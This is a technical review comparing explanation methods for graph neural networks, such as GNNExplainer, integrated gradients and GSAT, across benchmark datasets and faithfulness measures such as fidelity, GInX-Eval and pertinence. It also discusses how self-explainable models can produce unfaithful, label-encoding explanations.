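On BA-2Motif, the three older methods have almost the same Jaccard score. The differences are much smaller than the variation between seeds for GNNExplainer and integrated gradients. The methods differ more clearly in AUROC, where integrated gradients scores highest despite having the lowest Jaccard score. Its top five nodes included about as many motif nodes as those of the other methods, but it ranked the remaining motif nodes higher than they did.

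Integrated gradients is clearly ahead on Di-Halo-Benzene. Its average Jaccard score corresponds to about 7.3 hits among the eight atoms, compared with 5.2 for GSAT and 4.2 for GNNExplainer. The dataset suits attribution over node features because each atom's type is a one-hot vector, for which zero is a natural reference input, and the type of halogen determines a large part of the label. In BA-2Motif, by contrast, the only feature is the node's degree.

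GSAT's score of 0.48 on the molecules may not be a failure, because the two halogens and the shortest route between them are enough to identify the class. An explanation that found only this route would average 0.46 if the ortho, meta and para positions are equally common. If GSAT's network uses only the halogens and this route, its score should be nearly twice as high on para molecules as on ortho ones. Groß and colleagues don't report results by position, and other patterns of hits could produce the same average.

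On MNIST-75sp, integrated gradients scores only 0.02 higher than GSAT on Jaccard, which is too little to rank them given GSAT's standard deviation of 0.06. The AUROC gap of 0.06 is stronger evidence of a difference. Both methods score far below ranking patches by brightness, which would get a perfect score.

### How far to trust the 2026 figures

Some of the reported results are inconsistent. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients should have explained the same GINE on Di-Halo-Benzene, but the network's accuracy is listed as 1.00 for GNNExplainer and 0.97 for integrated gradients. A separate table gives this network an F1 score of 1.00. On MNIST-75sp, the ordinary GIN has an F1 score of 0.86 in one table and 0.89 or 0.90 in the other. Groß and colleagues may have applied each method to a different training run. The three-point accuracy difference is unlikely to explain the 0.47 gap in Jaccard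 score, but the comparison is less controlled than it appears.

They also report few details about the two post-hoc methods. They describe the reference input for integrated gradients but not the number of steps, and they give no learning rate, penalties or number of rounds for GNNExplainer. With PyTorch Geometric's default of 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01, a mask may still depend heavily on its random starting values. This could have contributed to GNNExplainer's standard deviation of 0.14 on BA-2Motif, but we can't tell how much without the settings.

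The B-cos networks had a small advantage in tuning. Groß and colleagues tried five values of B, from 1 to 3, and chose 2 after looking at both prediction performance and explanation AUROC. AUROC was still rising towards 1 at B = 3, so they did not choose the value that gave the best explanations. For GSAT, they used the default settings of the part that selects edges.

The B-cos scores also come from a different network. A gap of 0.30 between B-cos and integrated gradients on BA-2Motif could mean that integrated gradients explains an ordinary GIN poorly, or that the ordinary GIN relies less on the motif than the B-cos network does. Applying integrated gradients to the trained B-cos networks would help distinguish these possibilities.

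Groß and colleagues report that they could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on some datasets. On MNIST-75sp, their GSAT reached 89%, compared with 96.2% in the 2022 paper. But their ordinary GIN also reached only 90%, compared with 95.7%, so most of the shortfall is not specific to GSAT. They used 20,000 training graphs and removed edges between distant patches, which could have made the task harder for any GIN. The preprint appeared without their code, which they promised to release once the paper was accepted.

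### Why GSAT fell from 0.987 to 0.80

GSAT's AUROC on BA-2Motif fell by almost 19 points between the two studies, while GNNExplainer's rose from 0.674 to 0.82. The cause can't be poor accuracy, because GSAT classified every graph correctly in 2026. The 2022 result is not a fluke either, since Chen and colleagues later obtained nearly the same figure on BA-2Motifs. The studies differ in at least six ways:

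| | Miao and colleagues | Groß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | existing BA-2Motifs | regenerated, with degree as the feature |
| Elements scored | edges | nodes |
| Layers in GSAT's GIN | 2 | 4 |
| Target probability r | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | falls from 1 to 0.1 |
| Penalty | KL divergence | printed as BCE(mask, 1 − r) |

If GSAT gives every motif edge a score of 1 and every other edge 0.7, it ranks the edges perfectly. Scoring each node by the mean or maximum of its edge scores then ranks the motif nodes first, but using the sum can rank well-connected background nodes above some of them.

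The sum could therefore lower AUROC, but it doesn't fit the published results. With the usual spread of degrees in a Barabási–Albert tree, a rough calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.86 and a Jaccard score of about 0.3. GSAT's published AUROC was lower, at 0.80, and its Jaccard score was much higher, at 0.57, so node scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Averaging the scores of several edges reduces noise, which might explain part of GNNExplainer's improvement. If its edge scores were independent and normally distributed with an AUROC of 0.674, averaging them in pairs would raise AUROC to about 0.74, roughly halfway to 0.82.

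The regenerated graphs let a network read each node's degree directly, and the degrees are enough to determine the label, so a network trained on them doesn't need to use the whole motif. It may look for houses and predict "cycle" when it finds none, as DT+GNN did. If GSAT ranked the motif perfectly in graphs with houses and at random in graphs with cycles, it would average 0.57 on Jaccard and 0.75 on AUROC. The published scores are 0.57 and 0.80. The match could be a coincidence, but reporting scores for houses and cycles separately would be an easy way to test this explanation.

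The preprint is also inconsistent about which version of BA-2Motif it used. Its data description covers the regenerated version in detail, but its reproducibility statement lists BA-2Motif among the datasets that follow their original public distributions.

GSAT scores an edge using the vectors that the backbone GNN computes for its two end nodes. After two layers, each vector reflects only the node's close surroundings. After four, it reflects much of a 24-node graph, so an edge just outside the motif can look similar to one inside it.

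GSAT is sensitive to the backbone on this dataset. When Miao and colleagues replaced GIN with the four-layer PNA, AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.938, and to 0.890 for the fine-tuned version. PNA also aggregates messages differently from GIN, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

A higher target probability r in GSAT reduces the penalty for keeping unnecessary edges. The penalty for raising an edge's probability to 1 is 0.69 if r is 0.5 and 0.36 if r is 0.7. The model can then give high scores to more edges that it doesn't need, which lowers AUROC if those edges lie outside the motif. The falling temperature moves the sampled weights closer to 0 or 1 late in training, but its effect on the explanation is hard to predict.

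**The penalty.** Groß and colleagues print GSAT's penalty as BCE(mask, 1 − r), with r = 0.7. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. Read literally, the penalty for an edge with probability p is

−0.3·log p − 0.7·log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.3, not 0.7, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. GSAT's original penalty never exceeds 0.36 between 0.7 and 1. The table compares the two, after subtracting the minimum of the printed version so that both start from 0:

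| p | Original penalty, r = 0.7 | Printed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.36 | no limit |

The printed penalty could still rank the edges correctly. In the path example, averaging it over the three edges and adding it to the classification loss gives ab and bc a probability of 0.87 and cd a probability of 0.3, a larger gap than with the original penalty. But learning would be harder, because a five-node cycle stays intact in only 0.2% of draws if all edges have probabilities near 0.3, compared with 17% at 0.7.

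The formula may be a loose description. If "mask" means the probability of dropping an edge, a target of 0.3 for dropping it is the same as a target of 0.7 for keeping it, although the penalty in the formula would still have no upper limit. Groß and colleagues also write that they used the reference implementation of GSAT, which has the original penalty. The code would show which penalty they used.

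GSAT did not get worse on MNIST-75sp, where its AUROC was 0.834 in 2022 and 0.86 in 2026. A badly wrong penalty or a poor rule for converting edge scores to node scores should have lowered AUROC on both datasets. The regenerated graphs and the change of r from 0.5 to 0.7 are more likely causes, because they are specific to BA-2Motif. Both studies used an r of 0.7 on MNIST-75sp. The comparison is imperfect because Groß and colleagues altered the digit graphs too, and because Miao and colleagues used GSAT to score nodes on that dataset. Running the original GSAT code on the regenerated graphs, then changing one setting at a time, would identify the cause.

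### Running times

Once trained, GSAT is much faster than the post-hoc methods because the same forward pass produces both the prediction and the explanation. On BA-2Motif, GSAT took 0.44 milliseconds per graph, integrated gradients about 140 times as long, and GNNExplainer about 660 times as long. For all 900 test molecules, this comes to less than half a second for GSAT, about one minute for integrated gradients and nearly five minutes for GNNExplainer.

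The ratio between the running times of GNNExplainer and integrated gradients depends on their settings. GNNExplainer's time is roughly proportional to its number of rounds, and integrated gradients' time to its number of steps. Processing many graphs in one batch also lowers the time per graph, and Groß and colleagues do not specify the batch size for any method. The comparison reliably shows a large gap between GSAT and the other two methods, but not the exact ratios.

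These times leave out training. A user who already has a trained GNN would have to train GSAT as well, which took Miao and colleagues about 15 minutes on a large set of molecules. GNNExplainer could explain around 3,000 molecules in that time at the speed Groß and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different hardware. A third of a second per molecule is fast enough for a chemist who examines a few molecules, but speed matters more when explaining every prediction in a large screening library.

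### GNNExplainer and integrated gradients on 50,000 molecules

B-XAIC provides a larger comparison of the two post-hoc methods. Proszewska and colleagues took 50,000 drug-like molecules from the ChEMBL database and set seven tasks. Three ask whether a molecule contains boron, phosphorus or a halogen. The others ask whether it contains:

- an indole, which is a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with a nitrogen atom
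- any of a list of patterns, known as PAINS, that tend to cause false alarms in drug screening
- more than four rings
- a ring with more than six atoms

They tested nine explainers on a GIN but did not include GSAT. They measured AUROC on molecules with a specific rationale and applied their outlier test to the rest. The table includes saliency, which scores an input by its plain gradient, and guided backpropagation, a variant that filters the gradient as it passes back through the layers.

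| Method | Nodes: AUROC | Nodes: share passed | Edges: AUROC | Edges: share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 ± 0.27 | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.57 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.17 |
| Saliency | 0.82 ± 0.17 | 0.52 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 0.65 ± 0.15 | 0.37 ± 0.11 |

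Integrated gradients found the right atoms more often than GNNExplainer, whose AUROC was barely above chance. This agrees with the results of Groß and colleagues and of Fontanesi and colleagues. But both simpler gradient methods did better than integrated gradients here, so following a path from a zero input did not improve the ranking of atoms.

The order reverses for molecules that lack the pattern, where GNNExplainer produced fewer outliers than integrated gradients. Completeness requires integrated gradients to divide the whole change in output among the atoms even when the pattern is absent, so a single sulphur atom in a molecule of mostly carbon can easily get an unusual score. GNNExplainer's result is partly a real advantage, but a mask that marks many atoms high and many low also passes the outlier test.

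Neither method was much use for finding edges, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.57, so the advantage of integrated gradients is mainly on atoms. Its large standard deviation on nodes fits the results by task. All explainers did best on the three tasks about single atoms and worst on those about the number or size of rings. Atom types are in the input features, but ring size depends on how the atoms are connected.

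Proszewska and colleagues chose GIN for these comparisons because it predicted so well that they thought it probably used the right chemistry. They say its F1 scores were above 98% on every task, but their results show about 93% for both PAINS and large rings. They also acknowledge that they can't guarantee the network relied on the intended patterns. On PAINS, explanations matched the rationale better for architectures that predicted better, so some of the poor scores may reflect what the weaker networks failed to learn.

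### Changing the backbone

All the comparisons above rely mainly on GIN, and another backbone could change the ranking. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that several earlier comparisons tested only one architecture, so they could not show how architecture affects explanations. Their own study covers ten explainers, eight architectures and six datasets, with both node and graph classification tasks. The architectures include networks that aggregate by sum, by mean and by learned attention weights, and two that use learned pooling instead of simple pooling.

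Even two studies that both apply GNNExplainer to GIN may be explaining quite different computations, because the name GIN covers different networks. Longa and colleagues use a version with a single-layer update to keep the network simple. Miao and colleagues stack two GIN layers, and Groß and colleagues stack three or four. Groß and colleagues also apply the final classifier to every node before adding up the results, whereas Miao and colleagues combine the node vectors first.

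In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) tested nine post-hoc methods, including GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, on four architectures and six datasets. They found no clear winner across their measures. To compare the methods on nodes, they split each edge's score equally between the two nodes it connects. Each node's score is therefore half the sum of its edges' scores, which favours nodes with many edges.

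One of their tests does not depend on a planted motif. They take nodes that a trained network misclassifies, connect each to training nodes that share its true label, and retrain the network. If a node's prediction is now correct, the added edges probably changed it, so a good explanation should include them. They measure what share of the added edges the explanation includes and what share of the explanation consists of added edges. There is more reason to expect the network to use these edges than a planted motif, because the prediction changed after they were added. But retraining can also change a prediction for other reasons, so a few of the added edges may have played no part.

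## Whether a recovered rationale is what the model used

The network that solves BA-2Motifs by checking for a house's triangle predicts "cycle" whenever it finds none. An explanation of a "cycle" prediction that highlights the cycle's five nodes gets a Jaccard score of 1, but it misdescribes the network, which would still predict "cycle" if we deleted the whole cycle.

Conversely, when the graph contains a house, an explanation that selects only the triangle's three nodes describes this network correctly but scores 0.6, because it leaves out two of the five marked nodes.

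Deleting parts of the graph and running the network again can reveal both kinds of mismatch, and doesn't require a marked rationale.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the most common test of this kind. One version deletes the explanation and the other keeps nothing else. If R_i is the explanation of graph G_i, and N is the number of graphs, then

Fid+ = (1/N) · Σ [P(y_i | G_i) − P(y_i | G_i without R_i)]

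Fid− = (1/N) · Σ [P(y_i | G_i) − P(y_i | R_i alone)]

A high Fid+ means that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− means that it is sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also describes a score that combines them:

2 · Fid+ · (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

In the path a–b–c–d, the network gives c's label a probability of 0.88 if both ab and bc are present and 0.12 otherwise. Four possible explanations score as follows:

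| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| ab and bc | 0.76 | 0 | 0.86 |
| ab, bc and cd | 0.76 | 0 | 0.86 |
| cd | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |

The scores correctly rule out ab alone and cd alone. But the whole graph scores as well as the right explanation, so fidelity is useful only for comparing explanations of similar size.

Fidelity also depends on the choice of label y. Some papers use the label the network predicted, while *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the true one. If the network is wrong, deleting the evidence for its mistake raises the probability of the true label, so a correct explanation gets a negative Fid+. *GInX-Eval* takes the absolute value, so a rise in probability counts the same as a fall.

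For the network that predicts "cycle" by default, Fid+ is 0 whatever we delete from a cycle graph, which is correct because no part of the graph is necessary for that prediction. Fid− is also 0 for every explanation, even an empty one, so any explanation would look good if we used Fid− alone.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Both versions of fidelity, like GNNExplainer, run the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on. In MUTAG, an NO2 group has two bonds, while a whole molecule has about 30. If the prediction changes when only the group remains, the cause may be the missing atoms or the unfamiliar input.

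Amara and colleagues compared the vectors that a trained GIN computed for whole molecules and for explanations cut out of them. The vectors for explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those for non-toxic molecules, and the network classified these explanations as non-toxic, even though they were valid toxic fragments.

Fidelity also gave strange rankings. On BA-2Motifs, random scores had the highest fidelity. On MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten zeros and ones, the best result came from a ranking that puts the marked rationale last. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network handled the cut graphs poorly or did not rely on the rationale.

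Fidelity rankings also depend on how edges are deleted. When Amara and colleagues set edge weights to 0 instead of removing the edges, the top three explainers by fidelity changed on every dataset except Benzene. The two operations are equivalent for a GIN with an edge mask, but not for the GINE layers that the paper describes. Those layers add a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's vector, so an edge with weight 0 still carries a message.

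### Retraining on the cut graphs

GInX-Eval, the procedure that Amara and colleagues propose, lets the network adapt to the cut graphs:

1. Rank the edges of every graph by the explainer's scores.
2. Delete the top share t of the edges from both the training and test graphs.
3. Continue training the network on the cut training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs.

The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy. A high score means that the network could not regain its accuracy without the top-ranked edges, so those edges carried information about the label that it could not get from the rest of the graph.

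The procedure was tested on BA-HouseGrid, a new dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. These motifs were chosen because neither contains the other, unlike the house and cycle in BA-2Motifs. With retraining, accuracy dropped sharply after the top 10% of edges were deleted when the marked rationale determined the ranking, but only after 20% when the ranking was random. It didn't drop when the rationale ranking was inverted. Without retraining, even the inverted ranking lowered accuracy, so some of the loss came from testing the model on graphs unlike those it was trained on.

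Amara and colleagues tested the three methods in this report and nine others on six datasets. Integrated gradients, GradCAM and PGExplainer did no better than a random ranking. GNNExplainer and GSAT were competitive with both the random ranking and the marked rationale.

This is weak support for GNNExplainer and GSAT, because the random ranking did about as well as the marked rationale on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues suggest that a random selection includes a few important edges, and that losing those few is enough to break the pattern. Benzene was also the exception to their finding that gradient methods had the lowest scores, so the evidence against integrated gradients comes mostly from datasets where the rationale and random edges scored about the same. They also don't specify whether they ran integrated gradients over edge weights or node features, which can change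 its edge ranking completely.

Retraining also means that the test no longer measures the network that the explanation describes. Suppose a molecule has two NO2 groups and the original network used only one. If we delete that group, the retrained network can learn to use the other, so the GInX score stays low even though the explanation was right. The test is even less direct for GSAT, because Amara and colleagues retrained an ordinary GIN or GAT. Their result shows whether GSAT's top edges are informative, but not whether GSAT's own classifier relied on them.

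### Deleting only a few edges

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, keep the original network but delete fewer edges than ordinary fidelity does. Robust Fid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁. Robust Fid− keeps the whole explanation and deletes each of the other edges with probability 1 − α₂. Both average the fall in the network's predicted probability over many random deletions. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives ordinary fidelity. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, so each measure deletes only about a tenth of the edges it can delete, and the graph stays close to the training data.

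Their main experiment tested the measures themselves and did not score GNNExplainer, integrated gradients or GSAT. They started from the marked rationale, removed some of its edges and added irrelevant ones. They then checked whether fidelity got worse as the explanation moved further from the rationale. For Fid+, the ideal rank correlation is −1:

| Dataset | GCN: Fid+ | GCN: robust Fid+ | GIN: Fid+ | GIN: robust Fid+ |
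|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Robust Fid+ follows the distance from the marked rationale almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. But the experiment judges a measure of faithfulness by its agreement with that rationale, which is circular unless the network used it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exception, GIN on Tree-Grid, occurs because GIN generalises poorly on node classification. A measure that worked correctly could also give this result if the network did not rely on the grid.

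Fidelity still favours large explanations when fewer edges are deleted at a time, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that neither version of Fid+ depends on the number of irrelevant edges in the explanation. In the path example, robust Fid+ deletes ab and bc with the same probabilities whether or not the explanation also includes cd.

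One solution is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If we delete one edge at random from an explanation consisting of ab and bc, the probability always falls by 0.76. If the explanation also includes cd, a third of the deletions have no effect, and the average fall is 0.51.

Researchers enlarged GSAT's explanations of graphs with planted motifs from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The researchers' own score for necessity fell from 54 to 34 out of 100, while Robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

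The choice of test can also change which model looks best. On the same dataset, GSAT ranked second of three models for sufficiency when the test could replace everything outside the explanation with parts of another graph, but first when the test only deleted random edges.

### Comparing the order with random orders

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compare each explanation with random ones on the same network. They use three measures, with separate versions for edges and features:

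- Effective compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, starting with the highest-scored edge or feature. The count stops at 100, and lower is better.
- Pertinence is the share of these steps at which the network's output has fallen further than after the same number of changes in a random order. A random explanation should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties, because ties count as failures.
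- Stability is the similarity between two explanations of the same prediction, from 0 to 1.

Changing an edge means deleting it, and changing a feature means replacing its value with the value from a typical example for which the network makes a different prediction.

Pertinence partly controls for the problem of unfamiliar graphs, because the random order deletes just as many edges. But deleting one well-chosen group of edges can break a graph into pieces, while deleting scattered edges leaves it connected.

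The experiments covered eight post-hoc explainers on two-layer GCNs and GATs. They included neither GSAT nor graph classification. The average results for GNNExplainer and integrated gradients (IG) were:

| Task | Method | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Feature compactness | Edge compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Node classification | IG | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
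| Node regression | GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 40.7 |
| Node regression | IG | 0.90 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 24.9 |
| Edge classification | GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 44.7 | 63.3 |
| Edge classification | IG | 0.87 | 0.84 | 27.7 | 48.7 |
| Edge regression | GNNExplainer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Edge regression | IG | 0.77 | 0.98 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

Integrated gradients is ahead in every comparison. The gap is largest for edges, which GNNExplainer ranks almost at random. GNNExplainer scores features much better, and on node classification it almost matches integrated gradients. Multiplying each input by its gradient did about as well as integrated gradients on nearly every measure, so following a path from a reference input again added little.

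Nerini and colleagues attribute the gap to GNNExplainer's lack of access to the network's internals. This is unconvincing, because GNNExplainer also computes gradients through the network. A better explanation may be that its mask tends to follow the sign of an edge's effect rather than its size. If GNNExplainer pushes every helpful edge towards 1, it can separate helpful edges from harmful ones but rank the helpful ones arbitrarily, and pertinence depends on that ranking.

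These results contradict those of GInX-Eval, where GNNExplainer did better than integrated gradients. The tasks and most of the architectures differ, and Nerini and colleagues test which edges the existing network responds to, while GInX-Eval tests which edges a retrained network needs. For auditing a network already in use, pertinence is the more relevant measure.

Integrated gradients had a stability of 1.00 on all four tasks, as expected from a method with no randomness. GNNExplainer's was 0.96 to 0.99, but this may not mean that it ranks edges consistently. The measure scales each list of scores to length 1, then subtracts half the distance between the two lists from 1. If one run scores two edges 0.5 and 0.6, and the next scores them 0.6 and 0.5, their order reverses, but stability is still 0.91.

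### Explanations that encode the label

Inherently interpretable models such as GSAT could, in principle, avoid a limit on explanations of ordinary GNNs. Azzolin and colleagues' 2025 paper calls an explanation strictly faithful if every change inside it affects the output and no change outside it does. An injective GNN gives different inputs different outputs, so every part of the graph that can reach the prediction matters at least slightly, and the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole computation graph, which is useless to a reader. A model whose classifier receives only a selected subgraph can have a smaller faithful explanation.

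Such a model still has to choose the subgraph, and may solve the task while doing so. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations in the faithfulness of several of these models, and in the measures used to test them, in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*. Azzolin and colleagues later described a complete failure of faithfulness in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain*.

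Their example is a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that have no edges. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph contains the green and violet nodes, so they carry no information about the label. Now consider a model with two parts:

1. The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
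2. The classifier sees only the selected node. It predicts "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

The model is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. The classifier gets the answer from the selected node, which doesn't show how the model reached that answer. Swapping green and violet in both the node selector and the classifier would give an equally accurate model with the opposite explanations.

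Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and four similar models can reach the lowest possible expected loss this way. The proof assumes that the graph determines the label, that the selector makes a clear choice, and that every graph contains one fixed node for each class. It shows that such a solution exists, not that training will find it. The selector must also be able to pass information to the green and violet nodes, and ordinary message passing cannot do this if those nodes have no edges. But they report that explanations of this kind can also emerge in normal training. Their experiments also show that a model's makers can deliberately produce misleading explanations, even ones that match the marked rationale, with little loss of accuracy.

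The information bottleneck behind GSAT does not prevent this. Under Miao and colleagues' objective, a subgraph is optimal if it determines the label and the label determines it. The green or violet node meets both conditions. If the two labels are equally common, selecting it scores 0.69·(1 − β). Selecting all the red and blue nodes would be a more faithful explanation, but it scores lower because it reveals more about the graph.

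### Detecting the failure

A test must run the whole model again after changing the graph, because the selector is the part that uses the hidden evidence. Even then, the result depends on the change. Suppose a graph has six red and four blue nodes, so the model selects green and predicts "negative" with a probability of 1. If the classifier outputs 0.5 when it receives neither green nor violet, the tests give these results:

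| Change to the graph | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the green node | the probability falls to 0.5 | the explanation is necessary |
| Keep only the green node | still "negative", since 0 red and 0 blue is a tie | the explanation is sufficient |
| Delete random edges | still "negative", since the counts stay the same | the explanation is sufficient |
| Delete three red nodes | "positive", since blue is now ahead | the explanation is not sufficient |
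| Replace the red and blue nodes with those of a positive graph | "positive" | the explanation is not sufficient |

This explanation would pass ordinary fidelity on both counts, and it would also pass robust Fid−. Only the last two changes reveal that it is unfaithful. Azzolin and colleagues found that most existing measures can miss such failures. They propose a new measure, EST, which tests sufficiency with every kind of change the earlier measures use. They report that EST reliably identified these explanations as unfaithful, whether they were produced by design or arose in normal training.

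GSAT's classifier may not need a code. GSAT leaves unselected parts of the graph at a weight of about 0.7, so the classifier can often count the red and blue nodes itself. This makes GSAT less likely to learn the code in practice, but nodes outside the explanation can then affect the prediction, so the explanation is incomplete.

Another response is to change the model. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) adds a simple linear classifier alongside a model such as GSAT, so that the linear classifier can learn a rule about how many nodes of each kind a graph contains while GSAT looks for a motif. On a dataset that required both, the combined model's explanations were considerably more faithful. They did not clearly improve on GOODMotif, where the linear classifier offers no advantage.
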